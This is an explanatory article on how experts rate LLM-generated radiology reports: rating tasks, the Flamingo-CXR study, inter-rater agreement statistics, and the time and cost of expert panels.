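# Expert Evaluation of LLM-Generated Radiology Reports: Why It Is Hard to Scale and How Rater Expertise Shapes It

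## Generated radiology reports and the ways people rate them

A radiology report is the written account of a medical imaging examination, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, writes it for the referring doctor, who ordered the examination and will act on the result. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write these reports, shorten them or put them into plain language. Hospitals and developers need to know how good the output is.

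Software can quickly score a generated report by comparing its words or findings with those in a radiologist's report. These scores often miss clinical mistakes, so the usual standard is still for a doctor to read and judge the report, which is slow and expensive. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a 2026 review, found human evaluation for only 4 of 14 models, typically by two to four radiologists. With so few raters, the results depend heavily on who they are and what they are asked to do.

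### What a report contains and who acts on it

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, describes the usual order of a radiology report. The patient's details and the relevant clinical information come first. The body of the report covers the technique, the findings, anything that limits what the images can show, an answer to any specific question from the referring doctor, and a comparison with earlier scans. The report ends with the impression, which gives a diagnosis if possible or a list of candidate diagnoses if not, and sometimes includes advice on further tests.

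The findings and impression matter most in evaluations. The findings describe what is visible, such as a blunted angle at the base of the left lung. The impression gives the radiologist's conclusion, in this case a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

Guidelines largely agree on this order but agree less on how much to include. Of the six sets of guidelines in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, only three recommended reporting normal findings. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) accepts short reports for normal examinations. Yet in the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 77.8% of 144 clinicians wanted every organ system covered, normal or not. Even in a report written without a model, one doctor may want a sentence that another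 considers padding.

Referring doctors also differ in how much of a report they read. In *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, 60 of 107 clinicians read the entire report, 40 read the conclusion and skimmed the rest, and 7 read only the conclusion. A mistake in the impression therefore reaches almost everyone, but a mistake only in the findings may reach only slightly more than half. Patients are readers too, since the American College of Radiology recommends making all reports readily available to them.

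### From medical student to subspecialist

Medical students learn to read images but have no formal role in reporting. The American College of Radiology reserves interpretation, including drafts, for physicians and physicians in training. Students who rate reports have usually never written one that a patient's treatment depended on.

After medical school, qualified doctors train in a specialty as residents. ACGME (2026), the council that accredits residency programs in the United States, requires 48 months of training in radiology. Residents may not interpret examinations without direct supervision until they have completed at least 12 months. After that they take on more responsibility, much of it at night. At the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St. Louis, at least three residents share the hospital's on-call work from 5 pm to 7 am on weekdays. They issue a preliminary report on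 every study they review, and senior colleagues are available by phone.

An attending radiologist has finished training and signs the final report. Microsoft's *Attending feedback loop* describes reporting software in which the attending edits the resident's draft directly and can attach teaching notes that stay out of the patient's record. In some departments, a fellow, who is a radiologist doing further training in one area, also reviews the draft before the attending does. Intelerad's *Resident Over-Reads Workflows* describes a process in which the resident, fellow and attending sign in that order, and only the attending's signature makes the report final. Attending radiologists therefore correct other people's drafts as part of their everyday work, which doesn't include scoring reports out of five.

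*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations from 21 overnight shifts. Consultants (the equivalent of attendings) reviewed the residents' reports and recorded 144 discrepancies, a rate of 14.5%. Most were minor, but 56 could have altered the patient's management.

Subspecialist radiologists have further training in one area, such as neuroradiology or breast imaging, and often re-read scans that arrive with patients from other hospitals. These second readings routinely produce disagreement. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* cites a review of 46 double-reading studies that found a pooled discrepancy rate of 7.7%, and 2.4% for discrepancies that affected patient management. A radiologist's disagreement with a generated report therefore doesn't necessarily mean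 the model made an error, since some of the same disagreement would have arisen over a colleague's report.

### The texts that models write

*Best Practices for Large Language Models in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that researchers have already demonstrated, including summarising, simplifying and structuring reports and catching speech-recognition errors. Sorting the output by the model's input and the intended reader helps with evaluation.

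Reports generated from images are the most ambitious kind. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives the scan and writes the findings and often the impression. The model can misread the scan, and to notice the error a rater needs the scan itself or at least a trustworthy report of it.

When a model writes only the impression (the report's conclusion), it works from findings that a radiologist has already dictated after reading the scan. The likely errors are different here, such as omitting a finding from the impression or turning a tentative observation into a firm diagnosis. A rater can catch most of these by comparing the impression with the findings.

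The radiologist receives a summary of the patient's record before reading the scan. This summary is not a report, and its worst fault is probably leaving out something relevant, such as an old cancer or a recent operation. To find the omission, someone has to go through the record itself.

Simplified reports are written for patients. They can be medically correct and still fail if they frighten the patient for no reason or make a serious result sound harmless. Radiologists can check the medical accuracy of these reports, but they are not the intended readers.

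Most of the rating methods below grew up around the report from images, and mainly around chest X-rays.

### Four rating tasks

**Scoring on a scale** is the simplest task to set up. For RadFM, a model that reads medical scans, three radiologists graded 400 test cases from 0 for garbled text to 5 for a correct answer, and the researchers averaged the grades. Other evaluators ask only whether a report is acceptable, and the result can depend on how the criterion is worded. In a study summarised by ReachMD, a medical news site, seven thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of generated chest reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable under a standard criterion, but the generated reports compared less well under a stricter one.

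**Counting errors** asks for more detail. The list that much later work uses comes from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. Six board-certified radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the reference report for the same patient, the one from routine care, and counted errors under six headings:

- False finding: the candidate has a pneumonia that the reference does not.
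- Omission: the reference has a pneumonia and the candidate does not.
- Wrong location, such as the left lung for the right.
- Wrong severity, such as a "large" effusion that is small.
- False comparison: the candidate has "unchanged since the last X-ray" and the reference has no such comparison.
- Omitted comparison: the candidate lacks a change since an earlier scan.

Under each heading, the radiologists counted clinically significant errors, which could change the patient's care, separately from insignificant ones.

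The number of error categories varies between studies. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) made wrong location and wrong position separate categories, for a total of seven. Their raters, an attending in internal medicine and a radiology resident, each rated 120 different reports, plus ten more to check agreement. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* used eight categories and two board-certified raters. Developers have also built the six original categories into automatic metrics. *ReEvalMed* (2025) criticises this practice because the categories are too coarse for clinical needs.

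A bigger gap for LLM-generated text is that none of the six headings covers bad writing. This may be because Yu and colleagues' candidates were existing reports from other patients, which software had picked for their similarity to the reference. Radiologists had written them, so they were unlikely to contain the repetitions and contradictions of a language model. *ReXErr-V1*, a later collection of reports with deliberate errors, includes both.

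**Choosing between reports** means picking the better of two reports on the same scan, without giving either a numerical score. Raters can sometimes declare a tie. If there are more than two reports, raters rank them. Researchers at Google had raters rank four reports for each of 246 chest X-rays, three from versions of Google's Med-PaLM M model and one from a radiologist. Some studies combine tasks. In *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation*, two radiologists graded the errors in three models' reports on 50 cases and then ranked the reports.

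**Correcting a report** is the rating method closest to the attending's normal job. In *ReFiSco*, a dataset of corrected chest reports, the radiologist gave every line one of five grades, from no error to an error that makes the case an emergency, then repaired each faulty line by deleting it, replacing it or inserting a new one. Correcting takes longer than scoring, but it produces a usable report and a record of every change.

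### One short report under all four tasks

Suppose a patient has a cough and fever. The chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the lower right lung, with a small effusion beside it. A model produces this invented report:

> There is consolidation in the right lower lobe, in keeping with pneumonia. The heart, with regard to its size, appears on the present examination to be of a size that lies within the normal range for heart size. There is no pneumothorax.

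The report correctly notes the pneumonia, the normal heart size, and the absence of a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). But it omits the effusion, and its second sentence takes about thirty words to say "Heart size is normal."

On a five-point scale, a rater who notices the missing effusion might give a 3, while another who overlooks it but finds the heart sentence too wordy might give a 4. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell that the raters objected to different things. If the form has a separate line for clarity, the wordy sentence gets its own low mark, and this is the only one of the four tasks that reliably gives wordiness a score.

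A rater counting errors would find one, the omitted effusion. The sentence about the heart is true, so it doesn't count as an error. Competent raters could disagree about whether the omission is clinically significant. The effusion is small, but fluid next to a pneumonia can become infected and need draining, and a referring doctor who knew about it might order another scan.

When raters choose between two reports, the result depends on which report the generated one is compared with. The generated report loses to a radiologist's version that is shorter and includes the effusion, but the vote alone doesn't show which fault decided the choice. It also loses to another model's version that omits the effusion but uses the shorter wording "Heart size is normal". That second loss reflects only wordiness, because both reports share the more dangerous fault of omitting the effusion.

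A rater asked to correct the report would add the sentence "There is a small right pleural effusion." This shows exactly what the report omitted, which a score or a vote cannot do. A radiologist will also shorten the heart sentence to four words if the instructions allow any change, but has to leave it alone if they allow only corrections of errors.

### The Flamingo-CXR study

An early large evaluation, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), used two of these tasks on the same cases. It tested Flamingo-CXR, which the researchers built at Google by training an existing vision-language model on chest X-rays and their reports. Sixteen certified radiologists in India judged 554 cases, with two raters for each report. A US hospital supplied 304 of the cases, mostly from intensive care, and a hospital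 group in India supplied the other 250. The researchers deliberately included many abnormal scans, 472 in all.

For the preference task, a rater saw one frontal X-ray with the generated report and the radiologist's original, in random order and without knowing which was which. The rater either picked the better report or judged neither better. Raters preferred the generated report or judged neither better in 43% of US cases and 60% of Indian cases.

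For the correction task, a rater saw the X-ray with a single report, again without knowing its source. The rater selected any passage they disagreed with, gave a reason (wrong finding, wrong location or wrong severity), marked whether the error was clinically significant and typed a replacement. Tanno and colleagues then worked out the average number of errors per report, with clinically significant ones in brackets here:

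| Cases | Generated reports | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| US, abnormal | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| India, normal | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |

On the Indian scans, the model's reports had fewer errors than the radiologists' own, but on the abnormal US scans they had about three times as many. The model worked from one image, while the original radiologists also had earlier scans and the patient's history. The raters had neither, and references to earlier scans counted as wrong findings, which probably inflates the error count for the original reports. The form also made omissions harder to mark than false statements. Raters could select a false "no effusion", but the invented report above never mentions effusion, so they would have nothing to select. They could still add the missing finding to a neighbouring sentence,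 but the list of reasons had no entry for it, so omissions of this kind may well be undercounted.

Tanno and colleagues also inserted the raters' corrections into the generated reports and reran the preference test, with different raters on each case. Among the Indian cases that had needed at least one edit, the share in which one or both raters found the report at least as good as the original rose from 63% to 80%. For the US cases, it rose from 54% to 66%. Some edits were poor. One kind replaced a whole sentence with the single word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which was more accurate but read oddly. Tanno and colleagues suspect that the edited reports lost some votes as a result.

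The result depends a good deal on how the two radiologists' votes are combined. The abstract gives a more favorable figure than 43%, reporting that at least one of the two radiologists "preferred" the generated report in over 60% of cases from both countries. The detailed results show that this figure includes ties and cases where the other radiologist chose the original. For the abnormal US scans, both radiologists judged the original better in 38% of cases.

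The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with different headline figures. According to *ChestX-Transcribe*, a later paper on report generation, raters in the published version preferred the generated report or judged it equal in 56.1% of intensive care cases and 77.7% of the other inpatient and outpatient cases. The rise from 43% and 60% can be read as an improvement in the model only if both versions used the same cases, raters and rule for combining votes.

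## How agreement between raters is measured and where disagreement comes from

In the Flamingo-CXR study, two radiologists rated each report. They often disagreed, so the study's headline figure depended on the rule for combining their votes. Many evaluations publish a measure of inter-rater agreement so that readers can see how much the raters disagreed. But on the same ratings, one measure can be near 0 and another near 1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures, which should support the same conclusion. For generated reports, they often don't.

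### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two radiologists check the same 100 generated reports, and each marks whether a report contains a clinically significant error.

| | B sees an error | B sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees an error | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A sees none | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of reports on which both raters gave the same answer, here 2 + 90 = 92%. That sounds excellent. But two raters who seldom mark an error will agree on most reports even if they mark them at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

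κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each radiologist marks 6% of the reports. If their marks were unrelated, both would mark the same report 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time, and both would pass the same report 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 88.7%. Observed agreement is 3.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is about 0.29.

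Researchers often put kappa values into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels 0.29 "fair". They could therefore correctly report the same 100 pairs of judgements in an abstract as 92% agreement or as "fair" agreement.

### Why rare errors lower kappa

Kappa is low in this example because errors are rare. Suppose the radiologists still disagreed on 8 reports, but both saw an error in 46 and neither saw one in the other 46. Percent agreement would still be 92%. Chance agreement would fall to 50%, and kappa would rise to 0.84.

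In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) calculated the size of this effect. If two raters each judge 90% of reports correctly, whether or not the report contains an error, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of reports however common errors are. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.64 when half the reports contain an error but only about 0.25 when 5% do. Kappa values from studies with different error rates are therefore not comparable, and the same raters will probably get a lower kappa after a developer reduces a model's error rate.

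The effect also occurs when nearly all the answers are wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded answers from two small models. Most of the answers were incorrect, and the physicians' observed agreement was high, but their chance-corrected agreement was lower.

Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. If both radiologists in the table had marked two of the errors that only one of them marked, percent agreement would have risen from 92% to 94%, and kappa from 0.29 to 0.54. A kappa estimated from a handful of errors is imprecise, so it needs a confidence interval.

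Gwet's answer was a different estimate of chance. Kappa's formula treats every rating as if it might have been a guess. Gwet assumed instead that raters guess only on some reports, those where they don't know the answer, and that a guess produces agreement half the time. How often they guess has to be estimated from the ratings. Gwet took an even split between "error" and "no error" as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided split as a sign of little. The resulting coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but uses

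p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of reports that the raters mark. This chance term can never exceed 0.5, as Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) point out in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. For the 100 reports it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.11, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. When exactly half the ratings are "error", AC1 and kappa are the same.

Gwet regarded low kappas of this kind as a paradox to be fixed. That view is persuasive if the aim is to learn whether raters mostly give the same answer, but less so if the aim is to find errors. In the table, each radiologist marked only a third of the errors the other marked, which cannot be seen from the AC1 of 0.91. Gwet's example is more extreme. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118, but they never agree that someone belongs in the rarer category. A statistic closely related to kappa is −0.03 for these data, while AC1 is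 0.94.

Geijer and colleagues add that the verbal labels made for kappa are inappropriate for AC1, so an AC1 of 0.91 should not be described as "almost perfect". Publishing the two-by-two table itself is safest, because readers can then calculate either coefficient and see how often raters agreed that an error was present.

### Agreement on a scale

On a five-point scale, raters who give a 4 and a 5 disagree less than raters who give a 1 and a 5. Plain kappa treats both disagreements the same. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close, and the usual "quadratic" weights deduct credit in proportion to the square of the distance between the scores.

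*TransXplainRRG* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Two radiologists sorted generated chest X-ray reports into risk categories and agreed on 55% of them. Kappa was 0.30 without weights and 0.45 with quadratic weights, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. On a different task, the radiologists agreed on every item, and kappa was undefined. This happens when every item gets the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

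Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected figure is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the scores among the reports. Alpha is 1 when raters never differ, 0 when they differ as much as shuffled scores would, and negative when they differ more. It can account for the distance between scores, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when radiologists leave some reports unscored. Geijer and colleagues mention as a drawback that alpha doesn't separate a steady bias from random scatter, so a rater who always scores one point low and a rater who scores erratically can both lower it.

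The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. Different versions of it can give very different results. Suppose one rater gives three reports 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. The second rater scores every report one point lower, but both rank the reports in the same order. The version of the ICC that measures consistency is a perfect 1, while the version that measures absolute agreement is 0.67. Consistency is enough for deciding which of two models writes better reports, but absolute agreement matters if a hospital wants to accept every report that scores at least 4. Geijer and colleagues consider an ICC impossible to interpret unless the researchers say which version they calculated. They also repeat a rule of thumb that calls for at least 30 varied items and three raters. Many radiology evaluations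 have fewer than three raters.

All these coefficients require the reports to vary in quality. If every report is about equally good, raters have little to agree on beyond that general verdict.

### High scores for simplified shoulder reports

In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, by Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT, running GPT-5, rewrote 100 shoulder MRI reports for patients. Three senior orthopaedic surgeons compared each version with the original and scored it from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For "misleading potential", a 5 meant a very low risk of misleading the patient. Every surgeon's median score was 5 on all four qualities.

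| Quality | All three surgeons gave 4 or 5 | Identical scores, range across pairs of surgeons | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 68–82% | −0.001 | 0.959 |
| Completeness | 86% | 54–65% | −0.010 | 0.931 |
| Understandability | 98% | 80–86% | −0.015 | 0.982 |
| Misleading potential | 86% | 62–74% | 0.047 | 0.941 |

The surgeons' agreement was no better than chance when measured by alpha, but almost complete when measured by AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient that gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

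Part of the gap comes from the different estimates of chance agreement, as in the example of the 100 reports, and the rest comes from the weights. Erdem and colleagues used quadratic weights, which count a 4 against a 5 as about 94% agreement, so a panel that rarely leaves the top two scores will almost always show high weighted agreement. Without weights, Gwet's coefficient fell to between 0.53 and 0.83. Alpha stayed near zero regardless of how they measured the distance between scores.

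Both results are accurate, because the surgeons agreed that nearly all the texts were good but not on which ones were worse. No text received a score of 3 or below from more than one surgeon on the same quality. Erdem and colleagues also interpret the scores this way, as a favourable overall judgement rather than evidence that the scale could distinguish better texts from poorer ones. A comparison of two good models on the same scale would have the same problem.

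### One rater and the average of a panel

Even when single raters are unreliable, their average can be dependable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k raters when one rater's reliability is r:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Part of the variance in one rater's scores comes from differences between the reports, and the rest is error. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the error variance by k, provided that the raters' errors are independent.

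| Raters averaged | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Reliability if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

At r = 0.6, averaging three raters is enough to push reliability past 0.8, and seven raters reach about 0.91. At r = 0.3, it takes ten raters to pass 0.8. Most of the gain comes from the first few raters.

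In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 mental health chatbot answers from four language models on eight qualities, such as correctness and empathy. The ICC was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of the three, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula's prediction. By the same formula, a panel would need eleven such psychiatrists to reach 0.8.

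A paper can report either the single-rater ICC or the average-measures ICC, and the average-measures ICC is always higher when the single-rater ICC is between 0 and 1. "ICC 0.8" could therefore describe one very consistent radiologist or the average of ten inconsistent ones. The average-measures ICC is the right figure if the study's conclusions rest on the panel's mean score. If each report went to one rater, only the single-rater ICC applies, even if the researchers measured it on a subset that several people scored.

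The formula also doesn't account for mistakes that all the raters share. If ten radiologists work from a reference report that omits a fracture, they may all accept a generated report that omits it too, in which case their average rating will be highly reliable but wrong.

### What goes into a single score

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for educational testing, separates the influences on a score. Suppose a panel's average over all reports is 4, and one rater gives the invented pneumonia report, the one that omits a small effusion, a 2. The difference might break down like this:

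| Part of the score | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's average over all reports | | 4.0 |
| Report quality | The report omits an effusion, and all raters tend to mark it down | −1.0 |
| Rater severity | This rater scores every report low | −0.5 |
| Rater-by-report interaction | This rater treats many infected effusions and minds this omission more than others do | −1.0 |
| Residual | The rater happened to be in a generous mood | +0.5 |
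| Score given | | 2.0 |

Researchers cannot split a single score into these parts, so they estimate how much each part varies across all the ratings. This requires several raters to score the same reports. To separate the interaction from the residual, the same rater must also score the same report twice, preferably some weeks apart. Few evaluations of generated reports do this, so most cannot separate the two.

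*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with automated raters, distinguishes errors that change the order of the rated texts from errors that move all the scores up or down. Severity is the second kind of error when every rater scores every report, because a strict radiologist then lowers both models' averages equally and the difference between them stays the same. When different raters score different reports, a difference in severity can look like a difference in quality. Banerjee and colleagues' two raters, for example, each rated 120 different reports and shared only ten, which gives little evidence for telling a strict rater from a poor batch of reports. Analysts can correct for severity if there is enough overlap, but the interaction is harder to remove because it differs from report to report.

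The ICC for absolute agreement is the variation due to report quality divided by the total variation from all four parts. The consistency version leaves severity out of that total.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

The largest attempt to break down disagreement among medical raters concerns chatbot answers to health questions, not radiology reports. HealthBench, a test OpenAI built from health conversations, uses a language model to grade each answer against stated criteria, such as advising emergency care when needed. To check that grader, physicians separately judged whether answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

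Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model to physicians' "met" and "not met" labels. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation, so differences in how strictly physicians graded played a small part. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8%.

That 81.8% includes real differences between answers, which physicians may have agreed about, because the model had no term for the case itself. A rough calculation suggests how large these differences are. Physicians marked 77% of the labels "met". If their labels on a case were unrelated, two physicians would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), but they disagreed only 22.5% of the time. This implies that physicians judging the same case share a little over a third of the variation in labels. The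 criterion explains less than half of that shared variation, so about 20 of the 81.8 percentage points are probably real differences between answers. Most of the remainder is still interaction and residual, which can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked directly at which cases split the physicians. Little of what they tried helped:

- **Unusual raters.** Removing the votes of seven physicians with outlying marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.
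- **The specialty of the question.** Disagreement was 20.8% for family medicine, 24.1% for emergency medicine and 25.0% for ophthalmology. Across 26 specialties the differences were statistically detectable, but they amount to well under 1% of the variation, and no two specialties differed reliably from each other.
- **The specialty of the physician.** Physicians working within their own specialty disagreed about as much as those outside it. This test was weak, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had received.
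- **The criterion.** It explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.

Missing information made the clearest difference to how often raters disagreed. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the facts were complete but medicine has no settled answer. The second rate was almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. But this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

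Radiology evaluations often create this kind of gap. The raters in the Flamingo-CXR study saw a single X-ray without the patient's history or earlier scans. They may have disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about the missing facts, and supplying those facts could reduce the disagreement.

The small effect of rater severity may not carry over to radiology scores, because a "met" or "not met" judgement on a specific criterion leaves little room for strictness. On the five-point scales used by the three psychiatrists, the most generous rater averaged 4.19 and the strictest 3.64, and on one of the eight qualities the gap was 1.69 points. Three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists vary in general, but the contrast suggests that scores depend on the form of the question as well as on the rater.

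### Agreement depends on the finding

In radiology, disagreement depends largely on the abnormality. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a set of chest X-rays for testing language models. A language model first extracted findings from the original reports of 1,000 X-rays. Seventeen chest radiologists then checked these findings against the images, with three assigned to each X-ray. Kappa ranged from 0.81 for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest, to 0.48 for airspace opacity, a white area where something other than air fills the lung.

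Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *CheXthought*. They compared independent readings of 22,712 chest X-rays, each read by 2 to 36 people from a pool of 501 radiologists and trainees. Agreement rose modestly with training but varied far more between findings.

| Finding | Kappa, Wei and colleagues | Share of X-rays with the finding, Wei and colleagues | Kappa, Sharma and colleagues |
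|---|---|---|---|
| Hiatal hernia | 0.81 | 1.7% | – |
| Pneumothorax | 0.75 | 1.8% | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.76 | 45.5% | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 | 46.0% | 0.89 |
| Airspace opacity ("lung opacity" in CheXthought) | 0.48 | 84.6% | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | – | – | 0.30 |

The columns of kappas are not directly comparable. Sharma and colleagues compared readers with one another. Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with the majority vote of the three, which includes that radiologist's own vote and so tends to raise kappa. Their results for pleural effusion may reflect this. It appeared on nearly half of the X-rays, so kappa and AC1 should be almost equal, but kappa was 0.76 and AC1 only 0.67, probably because the two coefficients were calculated from different comparisons.

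The rarity of a finding doesn't explain how well raters agree on it. In REVEAL-CXR, hiatal hernia was one of the rarest findings and had the highest kappa, while airspace opacity was the most common and had both the lowest kappa and the lowest AC1 (0.50). Sharma and colleagues attribute low agreement to unclear definitions. In their study, the lowest kappa, 0.23, was for "pleural other", a catch-all label for thickening, plaques and scars that readers usually name individually. Fractures are also rare but are clearly defined, and their kappa was 0.70.

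For the invented report, two radiologists reading the X-ray would probably agree that there is an effusion and that the heart is normal in size. They would be less likely to agree that the white area in the right lower lobe is pneumonia, a diagnosis that depends partly on the patient's symptoms. An evaluation's overall kappa therefore depends on its mix of cases. Any panel will look more reliable on a set full of collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts than on a set full of possible pneumonias.

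### Carelessness and differences of opinion

The eight disagreements in the table of 100 reports could have arisen in at least two ways. Each radiologist may have been tired and overlooked four errors that the other caught. Or both may have noticed every omitted effusion but disagreed about which effusions were large enough to affect the patient's care. The counts, and therefore every coefficient, are the same in both cases. More time or a second look would help with oversights, but a difference of opinion calls for a clearer definition of "clinically significant" or a decision to report both views.

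Having raters score the same reports twice helps distinguish carelessness from firm differences of opinion, because a careless rater will often contradict their earlier score, while a rater with a firm opinion will repeat it. Even specialists can contradict themselves often. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis between harmless and cancerous, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. They may not have been careless, since a careful rater can judge a borderline case differently the second time.

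Asking raters for their reasons can also show why they disagree. The three psychiatrists used the same written scale and had practiced together for 90 minutes, yet on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" their single-rater ICC was 0.087 and alpha was −0.203. The pattern of scores was too regular to come from someone misreading the instructions, which these numbers alone might suggest. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

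In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said that to earn a high score, the chatbot had to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more generous one was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve it. The interviews support the first claim, although people asked to justify their scores afterwards may describe a more coherent rule than the one they used. The second claim is more doubtful for this item, because a scale that stated whether an explicit reminder was necessary would probably have brought the scores much closer together. But the researchers would have had to choose one psychiatrist's view over the other's and defend that choice.

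A rater who disagrees with the rest of the panel may be its most attentive member rather than an outlier to discard. In the shoulder MRI study, one of the three surgeons gave 32 of the 39 scores of 3 or below. When Erdem and colleagues compared the low-scoring texts with the original reports, the faults they found were omitted findings and understated injuries, either of which could falsely reassure a patient. They had used the median of the three surgeons' scores as the consensus, and no text had a median below 4.

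## Why the cost of expert evaluation grows so quickly

Averaging scores from several raters makes them more reliable, but each extra rater has to read every report. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration consider expert judgement the most clinically relevant way to test medical AI, but impractical for large datasets or large numbers of tools.

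### Counting the judgements

The number of judgements in an evaluation is a product:

judgements = cases × systems × criteria × raters

A study in Moscow shows how quickly the work of expert evaluation grows. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had six language models each summarise the health records of 30 patients for the radiologist. All the patients had had an abdominal CT scan. Three radiologists then judged each summary on six criteria, such as completeness and grammar, and agreed on a score.

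Three radiologists rating six summaries per patient, one from each model, on six criteria make 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 judgements per patient, or 3,240 for all 30 patients. A seventh model would add 540 judgements, and a fourth radiologist would add 1,080. Doubling the number of models, criteria, radiologists and patients would multiply the total by 16, to 51,840.

Hours don't grow in exact proportion to the number of judgements, because radiologists spend much of their time reading. The Moscow records were 2,000 to 4,600 words long. If a radiologist needs 15 minutes to read a record, 3 minutes to read a summary and 20 seconds to score each of six criteria, a patient with six summaries takes 15 + 6 × (3 + 2) = 45 minutes. Three radiologists would then need a total of 67.5 hours for 30 patients, before any discussion to reach consensus. If a different trio judged each of the six summaries, every trio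 would have to read the full records, and the total would rise to 180 hours for the same 3,240 judgements.

On these assumptions, doubling the number of criteria adds only 18 hours to the 67.5, while doubling the number of patients adds another 67.5. Dropping a few criteria therefore saves little time. Researchers who need to reduce the hours substantially have to use fewer patients, models or raters.

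### The price of an hour

Expert labelling by oncologists costs up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking automated judges with fewer human ratings. The figure comes from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, which reported a cost of $500 per hour of a US board-certified clinician's time. In that study, 12 board-certified oncologists and one fellow used 121 patient notes to trace the treatment of lung cancer patients through a clinical guideline. The study recruited them through data vendors, so the figure may include the vendors' fees as well as the doctors' pay. Radiologists who score short reports may also cost less than oncologists doing this long, difficult work.

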